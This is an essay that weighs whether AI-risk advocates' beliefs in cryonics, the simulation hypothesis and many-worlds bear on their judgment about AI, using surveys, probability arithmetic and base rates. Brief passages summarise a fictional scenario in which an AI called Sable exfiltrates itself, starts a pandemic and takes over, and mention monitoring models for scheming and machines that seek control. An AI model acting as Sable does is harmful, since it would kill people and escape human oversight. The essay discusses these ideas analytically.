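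The same three researchers later surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They described a patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and was intact down to the synapses. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be technologically possible one day. When asked more generally whether preservation could lead to some form of revival, 47% found the idea implausible and 28% found it plausible. Doctors who knew more about the procedures tended to be more optimistic, perhaps because they had learned something encouraging or because people who already like the idea are more likely to read about it.

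Neither survey gives the odds that cryonics will work, since both assumed excellent preservation and neither asked whether anyone would ever carry out a revival. The neuroscientists' median guess was that there is an even chance of a human whole-brain emulation by about 2125, so a customer who dies in 2050 might need 75 years of uninterrupted storage. But the surveys do make it hard to dismiss as foolish the belief that a preserved brain might hold memories.

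### Betting on a small chance

A person can buy cryonics without expecting it to work, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 25% chance that his brain will reach storage in good enough condition, a 40% chance that it will then stay there safely for as long as necessary, and a 20% chance that somebody will then be able and willing to revive him. The chance that all three happen is

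0.25 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.02

Someone who signs up for cryonics may be 98% sure that he will stay dead. Suppose cryonics will cost him $80,000 in all, revival would give him 50 more healthy years, and he values each year at $100,000. Revival is then worth $5 million to him, so a 2% chance of it is worth $100,000, more than he would pay. A neighbour with the same values who puts the chance at 0.1% should refuse, because the contract is worth only $5,000 to her.

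These figures are invented, but they show how little an observer may learn from a cryonics contract. The break-even chance here is 1.6%, so the purchase implies only that the customer thinks his chance is higher than that. He and his neighbour agree that cryonics will almost certainly fail, and nobody can measure the chance well enough to say whose estimate is closer. Someone could still criticise the customer, particularly if he is an effective altruist, for not spending the $80,000 on mosquito nets. That would be a criticism of his generosity, and selfish people can still judge evidence well.

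A well-known danger of this kind of reasoning is that a large enough prize can justify almost any scheme. If the customer expects to live another 10,000 years after revival, and values them all equally, the contract is worth buying even at a chance of one in 12,000. Cegłowski complained in his 2016 talk that AI alarmists are always multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. A listener has some reason to check whether a customer who justifies his contract this way relies on the same reasoning about AI, but has no such reason with the customer who assumes 50 years and a 2% chance.

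Surveys of LessWrong readers show that at least some cryonics customers think it is unlikely to work. In the 2013 survey, newcomers put the chance of reviving an average frozen person at 21%, while experienced members put it at 15%. Yet none of the newcomers had signed up, compared with 13% of the experienced members. Scott Alexander, who ran several of these surveys, suggested that experienced members were more willing to bet against the odds when the prize was large enough.

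The low average among experienced members can mislead, however, because it comes from the many who never signed up. *LessWrong and cryonics*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes another reader's check of the same data. Experienced members who had signed up gave cryonics an average chance of 26%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't. Experienced members might also simply be older transhumanists, while many newcomers had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

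Gwern then combined five surveys from 2009 to 2014, with 3,920 responses. People with more "karma", the points that readers award for good posts, thought cryonics slightly less likely to work (a correlation of −0.04) and were slightly closer to signing up (0.06). Both correlations are in the direction Alexander noticed, but they are too small to lend much support to his explanation. The median estimate of the chance that cryonics would work was 10%.

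Even the members who had signed up for cryonics thought, on average, that it would probably fail. A critic who assumes that someone with a cryonics contract expects to be revived is therefore often mistaken at step 1 of the inference, identifying what the person believes.

The estimates may still be too high. If a perfectly preserved brain has a 40% chance of retaining enough information, an overall chance of 15% requires everything else to go right more than a third of the time. That seems optimistic for an average customer, whose brain may have gone without blood for hours. But overestimating the chance this way would be a much smaller mistake than expecting to wake up, and about half of the neuroscientists would start from a figure higher than 40%.

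### Bostrom's three options

The simulation hypothesis has a more formal argument behind it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that physics allows. Such a civilisation could run detailed simulations of its ancestors in which the simulated people were conscious. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer the size of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it would finish in at most about a millionth of a second.

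Bostrom then counts minds. Let P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become posthuman, I the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

(P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

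Suppose only 1% of civilisations survive (P), 1% of those are interested in running simulations (I), and each interested civilisation runs a million (N). P × I × N is then 100, and about 99% of people are simulated. When N is this large, the simulated fraction is small only if P or I is tiny. For example, if one civilisation in a billion survived and the other two values stayed the same, about one person in 100,000 would be simulated.

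Bostrom concludes that at least one of these three things is true:

1. almost no civilisation like ours survives to become posthuman;
2. almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running simulations of its ancestors;
3. almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

You need one more principle to get from the third option to a belief about yourself. Bostrom illustrates it with a gene that has no visible effects. If you know that 60% of people carry the gene and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 60% chance that you carry it. Likewise, if almost everyone is simulated and nothing about your experience shows whether you are, you should think you almost certainly are.

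The argument doesn't establish which option is true. In a popular version, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom wrote that it "does not purport to demonstrate that you are in a simulation". In the original paper, he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three, which puts the chance that we are simulated at about one in three. Cegłowski's retelling leaves out the first two options and goes straight to the conclusion that we are much more likely to be in a simulated world than the real one. A reader who knew only his version would think the believers more reckless than Bostrom is.

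The philosopher David Chalmers takes the simulation hypothesis seriously in his book *Reality+* (2022). He argues that we can't know we are not in a simulation, but that this matters less than people assume. If we are in one, tables and trees still exist, though they are ultimately made of digital processes, and most of our ordinary beliefs are still true. Bostrom also thought that discovering we were in a simulation should make little difference to daily life, since the best way to learn how our simulators had set up the world would still be to study it in the usual way.

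### Objections to the simulation argument

Cegłowski objects that people in a simulated world can't know anything about the world running it, where 2 + 2 might equal 5. He says anyone who accepts the simulation hypothesis may as well believe in magic, because whoever runs the simulation could raise the dead from a backup. His first point is a real problem for Bostrom, who estimated what computers can do from the physics of our own world. If our world is simulated, we may not be able to infer anything from that physics about the computer running it.

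A defender can reply by taking the two cases separately. If we are not simulated, our physics is the real physics, so the estimates hold as well as they ever did and the three options remain. If we are simulated, the estimates may be worthless, but the hypothesis is true anyway. This reply preserves the three-way choice, but it doesn't help someone who claims to be nearly certain that we are simulated, because the more confident he becomes, the less he can rely on the estimates that persuaded him.

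People can also reject Bostrom's starting assumption that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He calls it widely accepted and doesn't argue for it. If it is false, no conscious being is simulated, so your confidence that you are simulated can't exceed your confidence in the assumption. Someone who gives the assumption a 50% chance and, supposing it is true, splits their confidence evenly among the three options as Bostrom does, should put the chance that we are simulated at about one in six.

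Cegłowski mentions Elon Musk's view that the odds are a billion to one against our living in "base reality". On Bostrom's argument, a person could justify those odds only if they were about as sure that simulated brains would be conscious, that enough civilisations survive, and that enough of them want to run simulations. Nobody has grounds for such confidence in any of these claims. Musk's figure is much better evidence of bad judgment than Bostrom's figure of one in three.

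Others think we do have evidence about our own case. Graves, for example, objects that our universe looks hard to compute. Bostrom had already replied that the simulators would need to fill in only the details somebody was about to look at, and could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. That answers the objection but makes the hypothesis almost impossible to test. Hardly anything we observe could count against it if it fits both an apparently flawless world and a forgotten glitch. Bostrom does say that we would have strong evidence for it if people ran simulations of their own ancestors.

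A careful person can think the simulation argument fails, perhaps at its assumption about consciousness. But its premises are explicit, its arithmetic is correct, and philosophers still disagree about whether and where it goes wrong, so giving its conclusion a moderate probability is not a sign of bad judgment.

### Many worlds

Many rationalists also accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which may sound stranger than either cryonics or simulation. Quantum mechanics describes a particle in several states at once, but anyone who measures it finds only one. In the Copenhagen interpretation, which most students learn, the measurement yields one definite result and physicists shouldn't ask what the particle was doing beforehand. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe.

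The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a minority view among physicists but a respectable one. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), the latest large poll, found that 11% of 1,675 respondents thought many-worlds the most likely interpretation, while 35.7% chose Copenhagen. Many-worlds was the second most popular of the named interpretations, although more people chose "other" or had no opinion. The poll was open to readers of a physics magazine, so its respondents aren't a random sample. A 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, described in Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, put support for many-worlds at 15%. An earlier poll of 149 physicists, cited in *Has Anything Changed?* (2025), put it at 6%.

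Anyone who calls an AI researcher a crank for believing in many-worlds, the view that the universe is constantly splitting, would have to say the same of at least one physicist in twenty, and perhaps one in seven. A better question is how confident the researcher is. Only 24% of the researchers in the *Nature* survey thought that their favourite interpretation was correct, and the others regarded it as merely adequate or useful. Yudkowsky, who is not a physicist, has argued at length that many-worlds is plainly right. Critics can fairly object to his certainty, even though many specialists share his preference.

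### Four kinds of odd belief

People call a belief odd when it is unfamiliar, improbable, unsupported or refuted, and these are very different faults.

Beliefs sound strange to people who haven't come across them before. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, is unfamiliar to most people but ordinary to physicists. Holding such a belief is some evidence of what a person has read and whom they talk to, but not of bad judgment.

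An improbable belief is one that the evidence makes unlikely to be true, such as the belief that a particular cryonics customer will one day wake up. How much this belief counts against an AI-risk advocate depends on how strongly he holds it. If he gives the customer a 2% chance, he agrees with the sceptics that revival is improbable, and he may still have sensible reasons to sign up for cryonics. If he is sure the customer will wake up, he has ignored the delays after death, the unproven methods and the century or so of storage, and a listener has good reason to trust him less.

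An unsupported belief has little evidence for or against it. The belief that we live in a simulation is an example, since Bostrom's argument doesn't establish it and no observation has confirmed it. Asserting it as fact is some evidence of bad judgment, because nobody knows that it is true. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who says there is a reasonable chance of it and can explain why.

A refuted belief is one that the evidence has shown to be false, such as the belief that HIV does not cause AIDS. One version of cryonics, which holds that ordinary freezing leaves a brain intact, is also refuted. Researchers who froze brains slowly found large ice cavities and lost connections between neurons. A refuted belief is the best evidence of bad judgment, especially if the person has seen the refutation and still holds the belief. But a layperson can use this evidence only if they know that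 the belief is refuted, which is why Anderson restricts her criterion to theories that the public generally recognises as unfounded.

The viewer who learned that the computer scientist had a cryonics contract still doesn't know which kind of belief he holds. She could find out by asking him how likely he thinks he is to be revived. If he says 3%, and adds that the chance is probably lower if he dies alone at home, he has thought about the obvious objections and she has little reason to think less of his judgment. If he says 90%, she does have a reason, and she would have the same reason if he had never signed a contract.

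## Do these beliefs and the fear of AI come from the same source?

Suppose the computer scientist answers 90%. The viewer has a reason to doubt his judgment about cryonics, but she doesn't know whether the same fault affects what he says about AI. That depends on why he holds both beliefs. He may have derived them from the same premise, he may reason the same way about everything, or he may have learned them from the same people.

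### Shared premises

All three beliefs seem to assume that a mind is a physical process that something other than a living brain could carry out. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) describes the transhumanist version of this assumption, which is that a mind reduces to information, something more fundamental than its biochemistry.

The argument for AI risk requires only the modest claim that a machine can do what thinking does, such as making plans and inventing things. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains what they mean when they say a machine "wants" something. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares call that wanting to win, whether or not Stockfish feels anything. A cryonics customer who hopes to live on as a computer copy has to assume much more, because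 the copy must be conscious and must be the same person. Bostrom's simulation argument also assumes that the simulated people are conscious.

If only living tissue can be conscious, then the simulation hypothesis is false and nobody can be revived by copying their mind into a computer. But a machine that could plan a pandemic would still be just as dangerous.

A bigger mistake about minds would affect AI risk as well. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum effects that ordinary computers can't reproduce. If he is right, computers may never match people at some kinds of thinking. But many critics of the advocates also reject Penrose's view. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski listed six premises behind Bostrom's argument, including one he called "No Quantum Shenanigans", which he said most people would find easy to accept. If that premise is wrong, Cegłowski is wrong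 about it too, so the mistake can't show that the advocates have worse judgment than he does.

The other shared premise is that technology has few limits, at least in the near future. Someone could be wrong about what technology can ultimately do or about how soon it will do it. If molecular repair and planet-sized computers are impossible, one of the two imagined methods of reviving cryonics customers won't work, and Bostrom's simulators can't have the computer he had in mind, but only the most extravagant AI-risk scenarios are ruled out. If such things are possible but take centuries longer than expected, cryonics customers can stay frozen until then, but a forecast that AI may kill everyone by 2035 is wrong.

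### Does AI risk bring the other beliefs with it?

Cegłowski said that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to adopt a whole set of other beliefs. Graves, in his reply for MIRI, agreed that beliefs often cluster because they rest on similar principles, but said they remain distinct. A person can think that making AI safe is important and also think that settling the galaxy would be an unprofitable waste, or that molecular nanotechnology won't work.

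The dispute is partly about whether AI risk requires nanotechnology. If it did, a reader who gave nanotechnology a 1% chance would have to give AI risk 1% or less to be consistent. But someone can believe that a superintelligent machine could probably build tiny robots without believing that it could harm us only by building them.

A story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can help test this. In Kraus's summary, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space. Removing the probes from the story leaves the people on Earth no better off. Removing the microscopic factories makes more difference, because Sable needs electricity and computer chips. It would have to keep some people alive to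 produce them, or wait until there were enough ordinary robots. That would delay extinction or replace it with servitude, but either would count as AI risk.

Cegłowski's list also includes immortality and the resurrection of the dead, which he introduced as consequences of a *friendly* superintelligence. They belong to a future in which the disaster doesn't happen. Many advocates hope for them, but the warning about AI doesn't depend on them.

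The fear of AI can count against the other beliefs. The customer who gave himself a 2% chance of revival needed at least 1.6% to justify the price. If he left AI out of that estimate, and now thinks there is an even chance that it will kill everyone before anybody can revive him, his chance falls to 1% and he should cancel. He might keep the contract if he thinks a friendly AI would make revival much easier. Similarly, if AI usually destroys civilisations like ours, Bostrom's first option becomes more likely and we are less likely to be simulated, unless the AIs run simulations themselves.

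Graves was right that expecting superintelligence leads to some odd predictions. Where a shortage of good thinking holds a technology back, a machine that thinks better than people should speed up its development. He pointed out that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have sounded extreme in places. So Cegłowski was right that an advocate who expects superintelligence will probably expect other strange things too. But refuting one of those other expectations doesn't refute the warning about AI.

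An argument for AI risk like Yudkowsky and Soares's needs roughly the following premises. The table leaves out premises specific to cryonics and the simulation hypothesis.

| Premise of the argument for AI risk | Does cryonics need it? | Does the simulation hypothesis need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can reason and plan as well as people | Only if revival means running a copy of the brain | Yes |
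| Machines can become much more capable than people | No | No |
| Somebody will build such machines | No | No |
| The machines will act as if they have goals | No | No |
| Their makers can't reliably choose those goals | No | No |
| The machines could defeat people who resisted them | No | No |
| People won't notice and fix the problem in time | No | No |

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to settle the last three points. For example, engineers might use today's AI systems to help make later ones safe, or use cheap models to monitor more capable ones for scheming. An advocate may be wrong about all of this, but a listener can't tell that from his views on cryonics.

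Graves also listed five propositions that matter to his view, and said that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that a machine can grow more powerful without growing kinder. Another is that companies have strong economic reasons to build machines that pursue goals on their own. None of the five concerns life after death or whether our world is real.

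### A shared habit of reasoning

Two people can start from different premises and still make the same kind of mistake. Cegłowski suspected AI-risk advocates of trusting long abstract arguments too much and of multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities.

Long arguments are fragile. If the last six premises in the table each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be

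0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. To get that figure from six such premises, Yudkowsky would need to be about 99.9% sure of each. He and Soares can reply that AI could lead to disaster in many ways and turn out safely in very few, so optimists are the ones who need everything to go right. That would justify high confidence only if Yudkowsky and Soares had shown that the safe ways are so few. Kraus finds that they rely heavily on analogies with evolution, space probes and nuclear reactors, and calls such confidence premature.

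A listener who distrusts this habit should therefore discount the 99.5% heavily. She has less reason to discount an estimate of 10%, which already allows for a large chance that a premise is false. She shouldn't put the risk at zero either, because that would take a lot of confidence in an abstract argument of her own.

The complaint about tiny probabilities fits some philosophical writing better than it fits the warnings now in the news. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan says that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. Philosophers in these movements do debate whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people, but Brennan says they generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape. Brennan is a sympathetic source, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism.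 Still, Hubinger's public estimate was more than one in ten. With 8.3 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

Small probabilities come up again when an advocate asks for money. The danger may be 10%, but a single donation might reduce that probability by one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody can tell which. The donation would save about eight lives on average in the first case and less than a hundredth of a life in the second. Someone careless with such numbers may badly overrate a charity and still be right about the danger.

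Brennan also describes a phrase that rationalists and effective altruists use, "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point. They stop at different points. Some take AI risk seriously but reject the idea that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others think we might be living in a simulation but won't accept ethical arguments about infinite worlds. This counts against the idea that they accept the conclusion of every argument they hear. But Brennan admits that they can rarely explain why they stopped where they did, and that everyone becomes uncomfortable when the subject comes up. If someone rejects the next strange idea only as a matter of taste, a listener may wonder whether taste also explains their belief in AI risk.

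### One ideology or several?

The computer scientist may also have learned about cryonics and AI from the same people. Gebru and Torres make the most ambitious version of this claim in their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", published in *First Monday* in 2024. On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what a human mind can, became a dominant goal. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that the movement's prejudices survive in the field.

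Torres gave a fuller account for general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Torres compares the seven movements in the acronym to towns that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, in the late 1980s, and cosmism adds the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe. Each new movement grew out of earlier ones, many people shaped several of them, and all of them look to advanced technology for a vastly better future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for instance, knew each other from the early Extropian movement, and Bostrom has signed up with the cryonics company Alcor.

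This is decent evidence that the movements learned from the same people, but weaker evidence that their members hold the same beliefs. Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies in the bundle, but later in the article as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the second definition, an effective altruist who reads LessWrong qualifies even if they have no opinion about cryonics or outer space.

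Torres includes Marc Andreessen in the bundle, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to use it as an argument against AI risk. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who once described himself as a TESCREAList on Twitter, thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity and that building it is a moral duty. Yudkowsky thinks that building it with present methods would kill everyone. If the same ideology shaped both men, it can explain why they care so much about AI, but not why only Yudkowsky fears it.

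Brennan accepts that the two men share assumptions an outsider would miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice how much they agree about voting and free speech. But Brennan says Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, since many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects to the argument from origins. An idea doesn't become eugenic because a eugenicist had it first, just as a person doesn't become a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one.

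Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on safety grounds. They argue that engineers can properly test a system built for a specific purpose but not an undefined one such as AGI, and they question whether anyone should build it. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

If advocates learned from the same bad teachers, the effect on their views about AI would depend on what those teachers got wrong. Suppose Yudkowsky misunderstood how training shapes an AI's goals. Everyone who accepted his account without checking it would have inherited the mistake, however sensible they were otherwise. If he was wrong only about cryonics, his readers would have inherited that mistake, but their views on AI might still be sound.

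Cryonics has long had admirers on LessWrong, so a cryonics contract may be better evidence of where the computer scientist got his ideas than of how well he thinks. The viewer may decide that his judgment is good and still treat his opinion as partly a repeat of what she has already heard.

### How many opinions do a hundred people have?

Statisticians have a formula for how much repetition of this kind matters. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to be from the truth) is then

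variance of one person's error × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If *k* people made independent errors, the variance of their average would be the variance of one person's error divided by *k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.3, their opinions are worth 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent opinions, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that people don't share.

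| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If each person is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent estimates will be off by about 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will be off by about 5.5 points.

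A hundred more people from the same community would raise the effective number of independent estimates only from 3.26 to 3.29. One equally competent outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 4.26, if the listener gave that person's estimate enough weight. So it matters a great deal whether anyone came to worry about AI by another route. Farrell complains that a "monocultural community" of rationalists, longtermists and believers in the Singularity has largely captured the debate about AI. If he is right, the size of that community is little evidence that the worry is justified.

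The formula depends on how correlated people's errors are, not on how much their opinions agree. Two accountants who add up the same column correctly will agree without sharing any mistake. Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of AI-risk advocates, and nobody can until the right answer is clearer, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula also applies to people who dismiss AI risk, since they read and review one another's books. A hundred columnists who all learned from Cegłowski or Becker that AI risk is a religion may not count for many more than three independent ones.

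### People who came to the worry another way

Some people worried about AI long before the rationalist community existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a very intelligent machine could design even better ones, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took ideas from Good, so in this case the influence came from outside the community.

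Geoffrey Hinton is probably the best-known later example. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping to invent the methods behind modern AI. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One of his main reasons came from his own work. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned almost at once, which human brains can't do. He has since put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%.

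Hinton did have contact with the community, however. A *New Yorker* reporter heard him discussing the prospects for AI with Bostrom at a conference in 2015, when he still expected it no sooner than 2070. He also makes an argument that Bostrom and others had developed years earlier, that machines with almost any goal will try to gain more control because control helps with nearly everything. So Hinton had heard the case for AI risk, but he wasn't very alarmed by the timing and didn't simply adopt Bostrom's view. He changed his mind later, when the technology improved.

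Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, similarly says that he had known of the arguments for years without taking them to heart, and that ChatGPT made him reconsider. But Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are badly mistaken. Anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's views as independent evidence of danger also has to count LeCun's as evidence against it.

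In a footnote to his MIRI reply, Graves named ten AI researchers, including Hinton and Stuart Russell, as evidence that concern about AI looked respectable from the outside. One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, has since said that people shouldn't fear AI. Russell is a serious advocate of caution, but he is not entirely independent of Yudkowsky, because the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig cites Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI. Russell may have absorbed Yudkowsky's mistakes, or he may, as a leading expert, have examined some of Yudkowsky's ideas and found them worth teaching.

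Surveys reach less famous people, mostly further from Berkeley. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has long had ties to MIRI. But her team selected researchers for their publications, regardless of whether they belonged to any movement.

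A smaller survey, published by Severin Field in 2025, is better evidence about influence. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument about machines seeking control. Most of these experts can't have got their concern from a careful reading of LessWrong, where the term is common. However, "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction, and the experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. That could be because knowing the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people look them up.

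Staff at the AI companies see systems that nobody outside has seen, so they can contribute new evidence. They are also the group with the closest ties to the rationalists. Farrell says that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI, and that some of its staff left to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to humanity, was an early investor in Google DeepMind. Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon in September 2026, once worked at MIRI. His estimate may rest on what he has seen at Anthropic, but he was worried before he got there. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, not on making them safe. To know how much his warning adds, one would have to ask whether his worry began with the rationalists' blogs or with his work on the models.

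Public bodies now address the loss of human control over AI in official documents. The first *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries and published in January 2025, said that experts disagree greatly about how likely this is. In July 2025 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. People could work on either document without holding any view about cryonics. But Bengio chaired both the report and one of the groups that drafted the code, so the two are not fully independent. Farrell writes that Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues found that effective altruists built the field of AI safety around the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. Officials who want expert advice on that problem will often get it from people the movement trained or paid.

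## How often are people with many unorthodox views right?

A critic can argue that people who reject the standard view on many subjects are usually wrong, so an AI-risk advocate who also believes in cryonics is probably wrong about AI. The critic may not care why the advocate believes in cryonics, because the argument relies on a base rate, which is how common something is in a group before you know anything about the individual.

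### Hanson's challenge to contrarians

After a dispute with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a blog post called *Contrarian Excuses* that contrarian views are less accurate on average than standard ones. He concluded that a neutral outsider should give most of them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify looking into them. He said contrarians who want more credence should point to "strong outside indicators", signs that outsiders can observe and that tend to accompany contrarians being right.

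Hanson has signed up for cryonics, and in *What does it mean to be a contrarian?* he counts himself among the people who are especially eager to find mistakes in conventional wisdom. He warns that such people overestimate how often it is wrong, at least where real-world results put pressure on it to be accurate. Engineers' beliefs about bridges face a lot of that pressure, because bad bridges fall down. Beliefs about what machines will do once they are smarter than people have faced very little, so there is less reason to trust the conventional view there.

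He also rejects the usual excuses. People laughed at Galileo, but this shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. Contrarians who blame experts' biases have biases too. Some contrarians say that few people who have studied their case in detail disagree with it, but critics rarely have the patience to study it. The last point fits AI risk fairly well, since people who find the idea silly are unlikely to read a thousand pages about it.

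In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, described the same problem in theology. He observed that most specialists in the arguments for God's existence are theists, but nearly all of them were theists before they knew the arguments. Whether atheism counts as contrarian depends on the comparison group, since he put atheists at 2% of all people but about 73% of philosophers. He had the same difficulty with his own belief that advanced AI would probably turn out extremely badly. Most AI researchers hadn't thought much about it, and the people who had, including him, had no special record of successful forecasts. He also couldn't find a poll of cryobiologists on whether cryonics might work, which was one of his reasons for not signing up for it.

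Expert opinion on AI has changed since Hanson's post. A commenter there objected that computer scientists and AI researchers tended to reject the case for AI risk, and that most of its support came from philosophers and other non-experts. That was a reasonable outside indicator against the case, but by 2023 more than a third of the AI researchers in Grace's survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Hanson's base rate still applies to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but hardly to an advocate who puts the risk at 10%.

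### Remembered successes

Hanson gives no figures for how often contrarians are right, and there don't seem to be any good ones. To get them, someone would need a list of unorthodox claims compiled before anyone knew which were right.

The base rate of unorthodox claims turning out to be right depends heavily on which claims you group together. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle. Its members had seen many of these, and none had succeeded. Mathematicians later proved that the three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass, so the success rate has stayed at zero. But a few years before the announcement, a committee that included the chemist Lavoisier had examined a meteorite that witnesses said had fallen from the sky, and wrongly concluded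 that it hadn't. Witness reports backed by a physical object don't belong in the same group as attempts to square the circle.

Relying on remembered cases instead of a complete list can make unorthodox claims seem true more often than they are. Suppose people make 1,000 unorthodox claims and 20 are true. A century later, historians still write about 16 of the true ones, because they changed science, and about 10 of the 980 false ones, because they were funny or did a lot of harm. A reader of history will know of about 26 unorthodox claims, 62% of them true, even though only 2% of the original 1,000 were true.

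A blogger describes a small, informal check in *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*. The blogger used to take many contrarian views seriously because very clever people defended them at length. One was Hanson's view that health care does little for people's health, which the blogger gave up after Scott Alexander published a rebuttal. The blogger now has much less sympathy for contrarian views in general. This is one person's impression of a few disputes, but the blogger chose the views before knowing the outcome.

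People are also easily impressed by someone who was right once. If every unorthodox claim has a 2% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, someone who makes ten of them has an 18% chance of being right about at least one. Out of a thousand such people, around 180 would be right at least once, but their eleventh claim would still have a 2% chance of being true.

### Five scientists

Some very successful scientists held views that were badly wrong.

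| Scientist | Success | Discredited views | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton | Laws of motion and gravity (1687) | Alchemy, codes in the Bible | Alchemy, which he continued for years afterwards |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | Natural selection (1858) | Phrenology, spiritualism, opposition to vaccination | Phrenology came before, the others after |
| Linus Pauling | Nature of the chemical bond (Nobel Prize, 1954) | Large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer | The success |
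| Lynn Margulis | Origin of mitochondria and chloroplasts (1967) | Denial that HIV causes AIDS, conspiracy theories about 9/11 | The success |
| Kary Mullis | A method of copying DNA (1983; Nobel Prize, 1993) | Denial that HIV causes AIDS, astrology | The success |

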